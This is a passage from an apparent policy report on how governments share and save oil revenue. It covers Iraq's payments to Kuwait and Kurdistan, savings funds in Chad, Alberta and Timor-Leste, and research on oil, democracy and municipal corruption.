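Federal ministers also think Erbil hides oil. Deputy Prime Minister Mohammed Tamim said in an interview that Baghdad had intelligence pointing to more than 400,000 barrels a day, while Erbil reported 265,000, and wanted to know where the rest went. Oil Minister Basim Mohammed Khudair cited the smuggling investigation when he called for federal control of the fields (Mahmoud, 2026, *Iraqi oil minister demands federal control of northern fields held by Kurdistan*). Baghdad also has a court ruling and an arbitration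 award in its favour.

Erbil replies that it has given up control of its exports and still can't rely on being paid. It says that 42 federal officials already supervise those exports, and cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate of 255,000 barrels a day. Even if Tamim's figure is right, the region would have to produce 450,000 barrels a day to deliver 400,000 after using 50,000 at home. Erbil wants Baghdad to pay salaries regardless of oil deliveries, since workers such as teachers have no control over oil production.

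The government in Erbil bases its legal case on the powers that the constitution leaves to regions. It also questions the Supreme Court's authority, because parliament never passed the law that the constitution requires to establish the court. Many Kurds also want an income of their own because, in the 1980s, governments in Baghdad used oil money to pay for an army that destroyed thousands of Kurdish villages.

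Better monitoring could establish how much oil the fields produce. Rudaw reports a plan to station SOMO employees there, which a Kurdish legislator welcomed as protection against inflated figures. The legal dispute is harder to settle because both governments can find support in the same legal articles.

### How the Kuwait fund collected its money

In 1991 the Security Council declared Iraq liable for losses from its invasion of Kuwait and set up the UN Compensation Commission to decide who should receive what. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures to restore peace. Governments and other bodies submitted about 2.7 million claims, worth $352 billion. Many were small. Someone who had fled Kuwait or Iraq could receive a fixed $2,500, and a family $5,000.

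The commission awarded about 15% of the amount claimed (TRT World's *UN ends Iraq's requirement to pay victims of Kuwait invasion*). The largest award was $14.7 billion to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, whose wells Iraqi troops had set on fire (The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*).

Iraq paid a percentage of its oil export revenue until it had covered the total. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022) gives these rates:

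| Period | Share of oil export revenue |
|---|---|
| 1991 to 2000 | 30% |
| 2000 to 2003 | 25% |
| 2003 to 2014 | 5% |
| 2015 to 2017 | Payments postponed |
| 2018 | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2020 to January 2022 | 3% |

The 30% levy took very little from Iraq in its first five years because Iraq refused the UN's terms for selling oil until 1996. Iraq then accepted the oil-for-food programme, which let it sell oil to buy food and medicine while other sanctions continued. Buyers paid into a UN account instead of paying the Iraqi government. From every $100, the UN sent $30 to the compensation fund before spending most of the rest on supplies for Iraqis.

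After the United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, the Security Council lifted the sanctions and cut the rate to 5%. Buyers now paid into an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, from which 5% went to the fund and the rest to Iraq. Iraqi legislators did not have to appropriate the fund's share, so they could not withhold it by failing to pass a budget.

Baghdad could have tried to stop the payments by telling buyers to use another bank. That would have broken a binding Security Council resolution that explicitly covered later Iraqi governments. For several years, it would also have put at risk a UN protection that stopped Iraq's other creditors from seizing its oil money. The United States also had enormous influence over the money because it was held in New York. In January 2020, after Iraq's parliament voted to expel American troops, Washington reportedly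 warned that Iraq could lose access to the account.

Iraq could change the rate only with the agreement of the commission's governing council, which had the same members as the Security Council. Most of the governing council's decisions needed nine of fifteen votes, but decisions about ensuring payment needed consensus, so any member could block a reduction.

The United Nations Compensation Commission made its last payment, $629,324,488, to Kuwait in January 2022 (UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation award* (2022)). By then, claimants had received every dollar the commission awarded them, but without interest, and a dollar bought about half of what it had in 1991.

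### Why Kuwait was paid and Kurdistan was not

In 2014 Iraq stopped paying both Kurdistan and Kuwait. It cut off Kurdistan early in the year, without needing anyone's permission. In December, with Islamic State holding much of the country and oil prices falling, it asked the UN Compensation Commission's governing council to postpone the Kuwait payments for a year. Kuwait supported the request. The council extended the postponement twice, then asked for a plan to complete the payments by the end of 2021, and Iraq finished two weeks late. Iraq and Kurdistan still disagree about who owes whom for the same years.

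Taking the money before it reached Baghdad clearly helped Kuwait, and Kurdistan once had the same protection. Under the oil-for-food programme, the UN set aside 13% of Iraq's oil revenue for the three Kurdish provinces and spent it there, even while Saddam Hussein, who had tried to crush Kurdistan, was still in power. Kurdistan lost this protection in 2003, when an Iraqi treasury that Kurdish politicians helped to run took control of the money.

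The UN provided both deduction at source and outside enforcement in those years, so their effects can't be separated. Erbil's own exports give a clearer view of deduction without enforcement. From 2014 to 2023 Erbil sold oil through Turkey and kept the money, again taking its share before Baghdad could touch it. But no outside authority defended its right to do so, and one arbitration award against Turkey ended the arrangement. Deduction at source seems to last only if someone powerful is willing to protect it.

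Outside enforcement also has limits. The Security Council could not collect from a government that preferred to leave its oil in the ground, as Iraq did until 1996. Few other bodies have comparable power, and the World Bank had much less when it made its agreement with Chad. An American promise to share AI profits with other countries would be even harder to enforce from outside, because the United States has a veto in the Security Council and its own central bank would probably hold the money.

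A fixed total also made it easier for Iraq to keep paying. At 5% of $90 billion in oil exports, Iraq owed the fund $4.5 billion a year. If the payments had been permanent, defaulting would have been worth $45 billion to a government that gave each year 10% less weight than the one before. But by late 2014 Iraq owed only about $4.6 billion in total, so it could save no more than that by defaulting. Kurdistan's claim has no end, and Baghdad has another reason to reduce it with every budget. Still, the fixed total can't be the whole explanation, because Iraq was paying 30% in the late 1990s, when the commission had yet to decide many of the largest claims.

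Kurdistan controlled oil and territory but did no better than Kuwait, which controlled no Iraqi oil, so control alone was not enough. Erbil's wells and armed forces provided an income when Baghdad stopped paying, but they were also a reason for Baghdad to stop. Losing Kirkuk then left Erbil worse off than before it began exporting. Control probably helped most while Baghdad feared that Kurdistan might leave Iraq with its oil, and much less once federal forces had shown that they could take the oil back.

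Kurds sit in parliament and have served in most Iraqi governments since 2003, but this did not protect Kurdistan's share. Cutting it from 17% to 12.67% freed about 4.3% of the shared budget for the rest of the country, where roughly six in seven Iraqis live. Kuwaitis had no vote in Iraq, but Iraqi legislators had no opportunity to cut Kuwait's share.

The Kuwait payments were also much easier to check. The fund only needed to know how much Iraq's exports had sold for, which the buyers' payments showed. Kurdistan's share depends on how much oil the region produces, what counts as a sovereign expense and how much Baghdad actually spends. Each government supplies some of those figures and distrusts the other's. SOMO employees at the wells could settle how much oil Kurdistan produces, but Erbil would still need a way to check Baghdad's accounts.

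## Do savings funds and spending rules restrain governments in other countries?

When commodity prices fell after 2014, many governments stopped following their own limits on spending and debt. In 2015 and 2016 only six countries fully kept their fiscal rules, while in 25 cases governments suspended, changed or ignored them, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *How Did Fiscal Rules Hold Up in the Commodity Price Crash?* The six were Norway, Botswana, Colombia, Indonesia, Liberia and Malaysia. Britain, Brazil and Chad were among those that broke theirs.

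Savings funds have a similar record. *Fiscal Rules and Resource Funds in Nonrenewable Resource Exporting Countries*, a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how governments in Ecuador, Papua New Guinea and elsewhere abolished their funds, while others changed the rules whenever they needed money. A country that copied Norway's fund would therefore have little reason to expect the same results.

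### Why a government might raid its own fund

A government can save without a fund by running a surplus and paying off debt, so Humphreys and Sandbu (2007), in *The Political Economy of Natural Resource Funds*, find the economic case for a separate fund surprisingly weak. They think a fund is useful only if it changes what politicians gain by spending or takes some control over spending away from them.

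In their model, two groups compete for power and whoever governs favours its own group. Suppose a country has 100 to spend over two periods. The governing group takes 80% of whatever the country spends while it is in office, and it has an even chance of losing office before the second period. Each group values money at the square root of what it receives, so extra money matters less the more it already has. If the government spends X now, its own group can expect

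√(0.8X) + ½√(0.8(100−X)) + ½√(0.2(100−X)).

A government sure of staying in office would spend 50 and save 50, but this one spends 64 because its rival may soon control the savings.

| Arrangement | Spent now | Saved | Value to governing group | Value to other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 64 | 36 | 11.18 | 7.60 |
| Spending cap of 50 | 50 | 50 | 11.07 | 7.91 |
| Cap of 50, and savings split equally later | 50 | 50 | 11.32 | 8.16 |

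The governing group is worse off under the cap alone, so it has a reason to break the cap. Both groups gain if they also agree on how to divide the savings. But whoever governs in the second period would rather take 80% than half, so they have a reason to break this agreement too.

Governments have more incentive to overspend when they are more likely to lose power and when the groups are more hostile to each other. Voters can reduce this incentive by punishing overspending, if they know how much money there was. Parties that expect to take turns in office may also hold back so that their rivals will do the same. A fund's rule lets them tell when a party has cheated, and Norway's 3% limit may partly serve this purpose.

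Humphreys and Sandbu used data from up to 91 countries to test whether checks on a leader's power affect how government spending responds to oil sales. Where leaders faced few checks, a doubling of oil sales raised government consumption (mostly wages and purchases) by 9.2%. If oil pays for 20% of that consumption, the government spends 46% of the extra money within a year. Where checks were strong, government consumption barely changed with oil sales. These results support their theory about politics, but they don't show whether savings funds restrain spending.

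### Careful governments may be the ones that create funds

Funds, like spending rules, can look effective simply because careful governments are more likely to adopt them. The economist Jeffrey Davis and colleagues found signs of this in 11 oil exporters and Chile between 1965 and 1999. Spending followed revenue less closely in some of the countries with funds, but Humphreys and Sandbu point out that this was already true before those countries created their funds. A fair test therefore has to compare each country with its own past, or with a country that was equally likely to create a fund and did not.

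### What larger studies found

An IMF team studied the oil boom of the early 2000s, when the average price rose from $18 a barrel in 1999 to $53 in 2005. *Oil Boom Tests Producing Countries* (Ossowski, Villafuerte and colleagues, 2007) reports that governments used close to half of their extra oil revenue to raise spending or collect less from other sources. The team's full analysis, published in 2008, found no statistically significant effect of either funds or fiscal rules. This does not rule out a modest effect, which a sample of about 30 countries could easily miss.

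*From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (Sugawara, 2014) then used a larger sample and found that spending was steadier in countries with stabilisation funds, which save money when prices are high and release it when they are low. *An Econometric Study on the Classification and Effectiveness of Natural Resource Funds* (Taguchi and Ganbayar, 2022) and *Do Sovereign Wealth Funds Reduce Fiscal Policy Pro-cyclicality?* (Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez, 2023) reached similar conclusions. *Fiscal Policy in Oil-exporting Countries* (Koh, 2017) found that the effect depended on a country's institutions.

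| Study | Sample | What it measured | Result for countries with funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ossowski and colleagues, 2008 analysis | 31 oil exporters, 1992–2005 | Budget balance without oil; spending growth; link between oil revenue and spending | No significant effect |
| Sugawara | 68 resource-rich countries, 1988–2012 | Volatility of spending | 13% lower |
| Koh | 42 oil exporters, 1960–2014 | Whether spending rises and falls with oil revenue | Weaker link where institutions are strong; little clear effect elsewhere |
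| Taguchi and Ganbayar | 41 resource-rich countries, 1996–2020 | Distance of spending from its average share of the economy | 13.6% lower, or 33.2% with good governance |
| Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez | 182 countries, 1980–2019 | Volatility of government consumption that the state of the economy does not explain | About 14% lower |

A 14% reduction is modest. If a government's spending growth typically differed from its expected path by 5 percentage points, a fund would reduce that gap to 4.3 points.

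Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez did the most to deal with selection. They estimated how likely each country was to create a stabilisation fund, using factors such as its income, inflation, foreign reserves and political institutions. Then they compared countries that had funds with countries that were about as likely to create one but hadn't. Their estimates imply that spending was 10% to 20% less volatile with a fund, depending on which countries they included.

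This method can't account for unrecorded causes, such as a cautious finance minister. The other method tries to account for them by making assumptions about how they relate to each other, and it implies a reduction of 45% to 54%. Both methods show a reduction, but their estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

#### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The favourable studies mostly measured whether spending was steady, not whether the government saved anything. A government that raised spending by 10% every year until the money ran out would show no volatility, while one that saved half its oil money but spent heavily in a recession would look unstable. The IMF's 2008 analysis used the budget balance, so it came closer to testing whether governments saved.

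Steady spending is still worthwhile. *Can Sovereign Wealth Funds Mitigate the Negative Impact of Volatility?* (Mohaddes and Raissi, 2018) finds that swings in commodity prices slow growth by reducing investment and productivity, and that sovereign wealth funds reduce this harm, especially in countries with better institutions.

Most of these studies also record only whether a country has a fund, so Norway counts the same as a country whose president withdraws money by decree. An average can therefore hide funds that fail completely. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *The $3.5 Trillion Question* names stabilisation funds in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, and Trinidad and Tobago that did not smooth spending. Crain and Devlin studied 71 countries from 1970 to 2000 and found that funds made budgets more volatile, particularly in oil exporters. *Natural Resource Funds and Their Stabilization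 Function* (Dymitrowska, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found no agreed answer, partly because they used different countries, years and measures of volatility.

The newest evidence on saving is discouraging. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) looked at 88 developing and emerging economies that export commodities. When prices rose by 1%, government revenue and spending were both about 0.4% higher after five years. The Bank thinks funds and rules helped some countries build up reserves over longer price cycles. But they have not held spending down after large price shocks, even though many more countries now have them.

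Fiscal rules in general have a similar record. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found widespread and persistent breaches of limits on deficits and debt. Countries with stronger rules had more disciplined budgets, but the selection problem applies here too.

### Chad: outside conditions that lost their force

Chad, one of the world's poorest countries, needed a pipeline of about 1,070 kilometres through Cameroon to export its oil. The oil companies wanted the World Bank involved to protect them against political risk, and the Bank wanted guarantees about the money. Chad therefore passed a law in 1999 that sent its royalties and dividends from the project to an account in London. Of this money, 10% would go to a fund for future generations, 72% to priorities such as health and education, 4.5% to the producing region and 13.5% to the general budget.

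The law had gaps from the start. It did not cover the bonuses companies paid for signing contracts, and Humphreys and Sandbu report that Chad spent its first oil money on the military. A committee that included civil society groups had to approve spending, but it lacked skilled staff and relied on the government to tell it what the companies had paid.

Chad's oil began to flow in 2003. By the end of 2005 rebels were threatening President Idriss Déby's government, which wanted more money for its army. Parliament abolished the future generations fund, made security a priority sector, and raised the general budget's share from 13.5% to 30%. The changes took effect in January 2006. The World Bank suspended $124 million in loans and had the London account frozen.

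Déby threatened to stop oil production. That July, Chad reached an agreement with the World Bank and promised to spend 70% of its budget on reducing poverty. But by 2008 Chad was collecting more than $1 billion a year from oil and had not kept its promises on poverty spending. In September it repaid the $65.7 million it owed the Bank for the project, which ended the arrangement.

Chad's experience shows why a penalty has to grow with the windfall. The Bank could threaten to withhold loans, but this mattered much less once the government had a billion dollars a year than when it had little other money. The Bank also had the most leverage before the companies built the pipeline, because until then it could help decide whether Chad would have any oil income to share. And because rebels might overthrow the government within months, it had a strong reason to spend immediately, as Humphreys and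 Sandbu's model predicts.

### Alberta: deposits that stopped

The Canadian province of Alberta created its Heritage Fund in 1976, the year Alaskans approved theirs. At first the province deposited 30% of its revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. In 1982 it began spending most of the fund's investment income through the ordinary budget. It cut the deposit rate to 15% in 1983 and stopped regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices had collapsed. Alberta was a stable democracy with working courts, so weak institutions can't explain these decisions.

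The fund held about C$12.7 billion in 1987 and about C$23 billion in early 2024. Prices more than doubled over that time, so the 2024 balance bought roughly a quarter less than the 1987 balance. The province made only occasional deposits during those years. In the 2022–23 budget year, it collected a record C$25.2 billion in resource revenue. Under the original rule, it would have deposited about C$7.6 billion of that in the fund.

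Alberta also saved by using surpluses in the 1990s and early 2000s to pay off its debt, and its low taxes let residents keep more of their income. But the province later went back into debt, and it had spent much of its oil money on services that it then had to pay for in some other way.

New deposits and reinvested income raised the fund to about C$30 billion in 2025, and the provincial government wants it to reach C$250 billion by 2050. To get there, the fund must grow almost 9% a year, including any money the province adds. The government did not restore the fixed share, so reaching the target depends largely on later governments choosing to save.

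Alaska's fund is worth about US$124,000 per resident and Alberta's about C$6,000. Some of this gap reflects Alaska's much smaller population and different costs of production. But Alaska's constitution requires deposits, while Alberta could end them with an ordinary law. Albertans also received no yearly dividend that would have made them notice what the fund was losing.

### Timor-Leste: a limit the government can explain its way past

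Timor-Leste, a small country that became independent in 2002, set up its Petroleum Fund in 2005 on Norway's model. All petroleum revenue goes into the fund, and the government withdraws money through the budget. The law defines a sustainable yearly withdrawal as

3% × (F + P),

where F is the fund's value and P is the present value of the petroleum revenue still to come. With $10 billion in the fund and $5 billion expected, the guideline would be $450 million. If the expected revenue turned out to be worth nothing, it would fall to $300 million. Norway avoids this problem by counting only the money already in its fund.

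Parliament can approve withdrawals above the guideline if the government explains why. The government has exceeded the guideline in nearly every year since 2009. In 2012 it withdrew about $1.5 billion, when the guideline was about $665 million.

Timor-Leste has a reasonable case for spending more than 3%. It began with very little electricity, few good roads and widespread poverty, and a child who goes without schooling now can't easily make up for it in twenty years. These needs justify temporary overspending on things that will raise future incomes. But withdrawals have also paid for the government's ordinary running costs, which is harder to justify because those costs continue after the money runs out.

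The fund held a little over $18 billion at the end of 2024, about ten times the size of the non-oil economy. If it earns 3% a year after inflation, it can pay out $540 million a year indefinitely. At that return, withdrawals of $1.2 billion a year would empty it in about 20 years. The last producing field shut down in 2025, and the country has not yet developed its large offshore gas field, Greater Sunrise.

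Even so, the fund has done better than Chad's. The government saved a lot of money during its best years, and anyone can compare its withdrawals with the guideline. But the requirement to explain a breach hasn't been enough to prevent one.

### Which design features have evidence behind them?

There is only weak evidence that limits on withdrawals work on their own, and making a limit legally binding does not seem to be enough. Timor-Leste has regularly exceeded a limit written into law, while Norway has mostly kept to a guideline that no court enforces. A limit can also restrain the wrong spending. The review for the Inter-American Development Bank cites a 2010 study by Arezki and Ismail, which found that rules in oil-exporting countries did little to slow everyday spending in booms but may have led to large cuts in public investment when prices fell.

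The best argument for automatic deposits is the contrast between Alaska and Alberta, but that is only one comparison. Deposits also don't guarantee saving if a government can borrow. Venezuela borrowed to make deposits around 2000, at higher interest rates than its fund earned, and Algeria and Gabon also paid into funds while in debt. For this reason, the same review recommends funds like Norway's, which grow only when the whole budget is in surplus. But it counted only three countries with such funds, Norway, Chile and Timor-Leste, so its advice is based more on sound accounting than on evidence from many countries.

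Public reporting is cheap and probably necessary to restrain spending, since voters can't punish overspending they don't know about. But it is not enough, because Timor-Leste reports its overspending and continues to overspend. The cross-country studies in the table do not isolate the effect of publishing a fund's accounts, and countries that publish them also tend to be better governed in other ways.

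More evidence supports sharing control over the budget. Humphreys and Sandbu found that oil money changed spending much less where leaders faced real checks. Koh found that funds worked better alongside good institutions, as did Taguchi and Ganbayar. But these studies measured how a whole country is governed, so they do not show that adding an independent committee to a fund would have the same effect. Chad's experience with such a committee suggests that it might not.

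Having outsiders hold a government's money worked for a while in Chad, where freezing the London account helped the World Bank get a new promise from the government. It worked for much longer in Iraq, where the Security Council backed Kuwait's claim. Humphreys and Sandbu propose that rich countries pay for a global clearing house to hold the savings of countries with weak institutions. It would accept only accounts with strict withdrawal limits, delay any change to those limits, and freeze the money after a coup. A government would still have to agree to put its money there, and could send later revenue somewhere else. No such clearing house exists, so the idea is untested.

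## Does oil revenue make governments less accountable?

Since about 1980, oil money has helped autocrats stay in power. It has not usually turned established democracies into autocracies, though very few democracies have depended on oil as heavily as the Gulf monarchies do. Elections don't guarantee that officials will spend the money well. In Brazil and Colombia, elected mayors who received large windfalls often achieved little with them.

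The resource curse combines several claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Oil slows economic growth | Weak as a general rule |
| Oil helps autocrats stay in power | Good for the years since about 1980 |
| Oil destroys established democracies | Weak for rich ones, but with few cases to go on |
| Windfalls increase corruption | Fairly good, mostly from studies of local government |
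| Oil causes civil war | Disputed, and probably dependent on circumstances |
| Governments spend windfalls less well than taxes | Good for Colombia, mixed elsewhere |
| People monitor windfalls less closely than taxes | Mixed |

### Growth and conflict

Oil can slow growth by pushing up a country's exchange rate, which makes its other exports more expensive and can drive its factories out of business. Early studies found that countries rich in resources grew more slowly. But the best-known ones measured resource wealth as exports divided by GDP, which makes poor countries look richer in resources than they are. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, those exports equal 50% of GDP in a $20 billion economy and 5% in a $200 billion economy. The first country might be poor because of a war, but it would still count as resource-rich, and its poverty would appear to be linked to oil.

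Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied what happened after major discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been rich in resources. Income per person rose once extraction began and stayed higher in the long run. Education improved and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. A country can therefore get richer from oil while its government becomes less accountable. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov's meta-analysis of growth research also found little support for a general resource curse, after allowing for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

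Studies disagree about whether oil discoveries lead to civil war. Lei and Michaels found more internal armed conflict within four to eight years of the discovery of a giant field, while Cotet and Tsui found little reliable evidence that discoveries led to political violence. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, note that Lei and Michaels included natural gas and used only the largest find, while Cotet and Tsui counted only oil but added up all the finds. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed this research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and linked petroleum to the start of conflicts only in low- and middle-income countries, and only under certain conditions.

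### How oil money could protect rulers

An earlier article, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), collected explanations from studies of individual oil states. The most influential is that oil revenue lets rulers leave people untaxed, and people may then demand less of their government. (Drago and Laine's intelligence curse applies similar reasoning to AI revenue.) Rulers who need taxes have to persuade people to pay them, and historians trace the growth of representative government in England and France partly to arguments over taxation. After companies found oil in Kuwait and Qatar, by contrast, the rulers became less accountable to local merchants. But John Waterbury, who studies the Middle East, doubts that taxes explain much there, because heavy taxation in the region has led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

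Rulers can also spend oil money on jobs, subsidies and contracts to win support. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped keep its ruling party in power. This spending can stop opposition from forming, since a business that depends on government contracts is unlikely to organise against the government.

Oil money also pays for soldiers and police. During a boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Cotet and Tsui found that oil discoveries increased military spending in non-democracies, which gives this explanation some support.

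Another explanation is that oil makes power more valuable, so politicians fight harder to keep it. Suppose holding office is worth 10 to a politician, and spending 3 on buying votes raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The votes are worth 2 on average, less than they cost. If oil raises the value of office to 50, the same votes are worth 10, more than they cost. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier argue that institutions that hold politicians to account weaken this incentive.

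Ross also considered whether oil-based growth fails to produce the educated, specialised workforce that has pressed for democracy elsewhere. Smith's finding that education improved after oil discoveries makes this explanation less likely.

These explanations suggest different remedies. Investing oil money abroad leaves less of it for patronage and police, but doesn't restore the taxes that citizens no longer pay. Norway has both a foreign fund and high taxes, so its experience can't show which matters more.

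### Comparing 113 countries

Ross tested these ideas with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared it with the country's fuel exports, as a percentage of GDP, five years earlier. He also took account of income, religion, membership of the OECD, other mineral exports and how democratic the country had been at the start of the five years. In simplified form, his result was

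democracy score = −0.0346 × oil exports + other factors.

If oil exports are 45% of GDP, about the level of Nigeria or Kuwait, the predicted score falls by about 1.5 points.

The model predicts more harm in poor countries. A country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income were $800 a person, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did not reduce democracy. This fits the theory, because farming brings less money to the state and employs far more people.

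The Middle East accounts for only part of the result. When Ross allowed for the possibility that the Arabian Peninsula was undemocratic for reasons other than oil, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

To find out why oil mattered, he added the possible explanations to the model one at a time. If oil harmed democracy only by keeping taxes low, its effect should have disappeared when he added taxes, but it fell by only 17%. It fell by 7% when he added government consumption and by 6% when he added military spending, and it grew slightly when he added the size of the armed forces. Taxes therefore explained more of oil's effect than the other measures did, but most of the effect remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one.

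The most serious problem with Ross's main result is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past, as he reports in a footnote. The result therefore came largely from differences between countries, which could have other causes. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it exported any oil, so oil can't explain how it became one. But nearly every other factor in the model also lost significance, which suggests that 27 years of data may have been too little for such a demanding test.

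### Two centuries of data

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to see whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals became less democratic as its resource income grew. Only eight did. Another 19 became more democratic, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a larger group of countries also found no tendency for resource income to make countries less democratic.

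Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. They argued that the history of oil countries alone can't show what would have happened without oil. If the average democracy score of oil countries rises from 30 to 40 while that of other countries rises from 40 to 65, the oil countries have become more democratic, but oil may still have held them back.

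They also pointed out that most of the two centuries say little about oil. Mexico became the first country to produce at least $100 of oil per person in 1918, and only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. When Andersen and Ross divided the more recent decades at 1980, they found these yearly rates of transition to democracy:

| Years | Countries without much oil | Countries with at least $100 of oil income a person |
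|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

A yearly transition rate of 3.70% gives about a 53% chance of a transition within 20 years, while a rate of 1.56% gives about 27%. Countries with more than $500 of oil income per person had a yearly rate of only 0.74% after 1980.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so rulers had less to spend on patronage or police. One estimate puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. When many dictatorships fell in the 1980s and 1990s, those with oil had the money to survive. The dates fit this explanation, but Andersen and Ross concede that they can't prove it without better data on nationalisation. They see support for it in work by Jones Luong and Weinthal, who argue that oil does harm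 only when the government dominates the industry.

Estimates of oil's effect on democracy also depend on how much time is allowed for the effect to appear. In their main tests, Haber and Menaldo looked at changes in democracy from one year to the next. But many oil states have savings funds or borrow when prices fall, so a ruler may not have to cut spending in a bad year for oil. When Andersen and Ross allowed five years instead of one, the estimated effect grew almost fivefold.

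The size of the effect is still uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even with the 1984 start date, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy over time within oil-producing countries.

Something else that changed around 1980 could be responsible. Many of the new democracies were in Latin America and eastern Europe, and most had little oil. But Andersen and Ross account for democratic trends in each region in their models. They also reworked Haber and Menaldo's comparison of oil countries with their neighbours in four ways to allow for a change in 1980. In all four versions, oil was associated with less democracy after that year, and the result was statistically significant in three. Democracy scores have also tended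 to rise in countries once their oil production starts to fall.

Together, these findings are good evidence that oil has protected autocrats in recent decades. The longer history suggests that the effect depends on who receives the money, because oil helped rulers much less when foreign companies kept most of the profit.

### Does oil weaken established democracies?

Oil income may help dictators stay in power without undermining existing democracies. Andersen and Ross note that other studies found no average effect of oil income on countries that were already democratic. Tsui found that larger oil discoveries slowed transitions to democracy but did not harm existing democracies.

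Masi and Ricciuti examined this country by country. They took the year a country's oil discoveries peaked, rather than its first discovery, as the event to study. They expected rulers who foresaw fewer new finds to try harder to keep rivals away from what was left, unless democratic institutions stopped them.

For each country, Masi and Ricciuti built a comparison from countries that had not had such a peak. Colombia's was 88% Spain, 6% Zambia, 5% Tanzania and 1% Nepal. A computer chose these weights so that the mixture resembled Colombia in the ten years before its peak in 1992. If Colombia had then become much less democratic than the mixture, the peak would have been a likely cause. To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for each comparison country as if it had also had a peak in 1992.

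They found a good match for 12 countries. On average, democracy was 8% lower after the peak than in the comparisons, but the results varied widely. Cameroon ended up at −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison reached 6. Brazil fell behind for about ten years and then caught up. Gabon became more democratic than its comparison, but only after violent protests in 1990 forced the president to accept reforms. India and Colombia, the only two countries that had been highly democratic before the peak, showed no clear effect.

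Two countries are too few to show that democratic institutions protect against the effects of oil. The comparison for India is also not very convincing, because the comparison group consisted mostly of Japan and Costa Rica and had more than five times India's income per person.

Norway, Britain and the United States have also produced a lot of oil and remained democratic, but none of them has relied on it as heavily as the Gulf states do. In Ross's list of the most oil-reliant countries, which mostly uses 1995 data, fuel exports equal 13% of Norway's economy and 46% of Kuwait's. Venezuela, at 19%, was the only democracy on the list that relied on oil more than Norway. Hugo Chávez won the presidency there in 1998 and then weakened the courts and other checks on his power, while a long oil boom paid for popular social programmes. Years of economic decline also contributed, because they had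 already discredited the older parties. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades, but that record was not enough to protect its democracy.

In his 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, Ross argues that oil can make rich democracies with strong institutions more stable and poorer or weaker ones more likely to fail.

### Windfalls in Brazilian and Colombian towns

A country can hold elections while its officials waste or steal public money. Comparing towns within one country is a good way to study this, because the towns share a constitution, a currency and national courts.

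The Brazilian oil company Petrobras pays royalties that go partly to municipalities. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) found that municipalities with more oil received more money and reported spending more on public services. But surveys and government records showed much smaller improvements in services, infrastructure and household income than the reported spending should have produced, and sometimes none. A 2009 version of the paper used news reports and federal police data to look for the missing money, and found that very large oil output led to more alleged illegal activity involving mayors. This measure is imperfect because journalists and police may watch rich towns more closely.

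Brollo and her co-authors studied federal transfers to Brazilian municipalities. The transfers depend on population and jump at certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than an otherwise similar town just below it. According to Masi and Ricciuti's summary, the extra money increased corruption, helped incumbents stay in office and lowered the quality of politicians. Since none of the money came from oil, any money that a town does not have to raise from its residents may have these effects.

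The prospect of oil may be enough to cause harm. Vicente compared the African island state of São Tomé and Príncipe, which announced a large oil discovery in the late 1990s, with Cape Verde, which has a similar history but no oil. Perceived corruption in São Tomé rose by almost 10% after the announcement and later fell slightly. Bhattacharyya and Hodler found that across countries, natural resources increased corruption only where governments had been undemocratic for most of the period since 1956. The Brazilian results show that elections do not always prevent such corruption.

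#### Royalties against property tax

In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) compared tax and oil revenue in Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011 to test whether a badly run town wastes tax money as readily as oil money.

Oil royalties equalled output × world price × exchange rate × royalty rate, so if the world price rose by half, the royalties on a given amount of oil did too. Property tax revenue rose when a national agency revalued the town's land and buildings, and mayors had little control over the timing. Martínez could therefore see what happened when each kind of income rose for reasons that had little to do with how well the town was run.

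The law required towns to spend oil royalties on education, health and water until they met five targets, while they could spend most of their property tax as they liked. Even so, an extra peso of property tax had at least ten times the effect on those services of an extra peso of royalties. Property tax increased school enrolment and improved water quality, while royalties did almost nothing.

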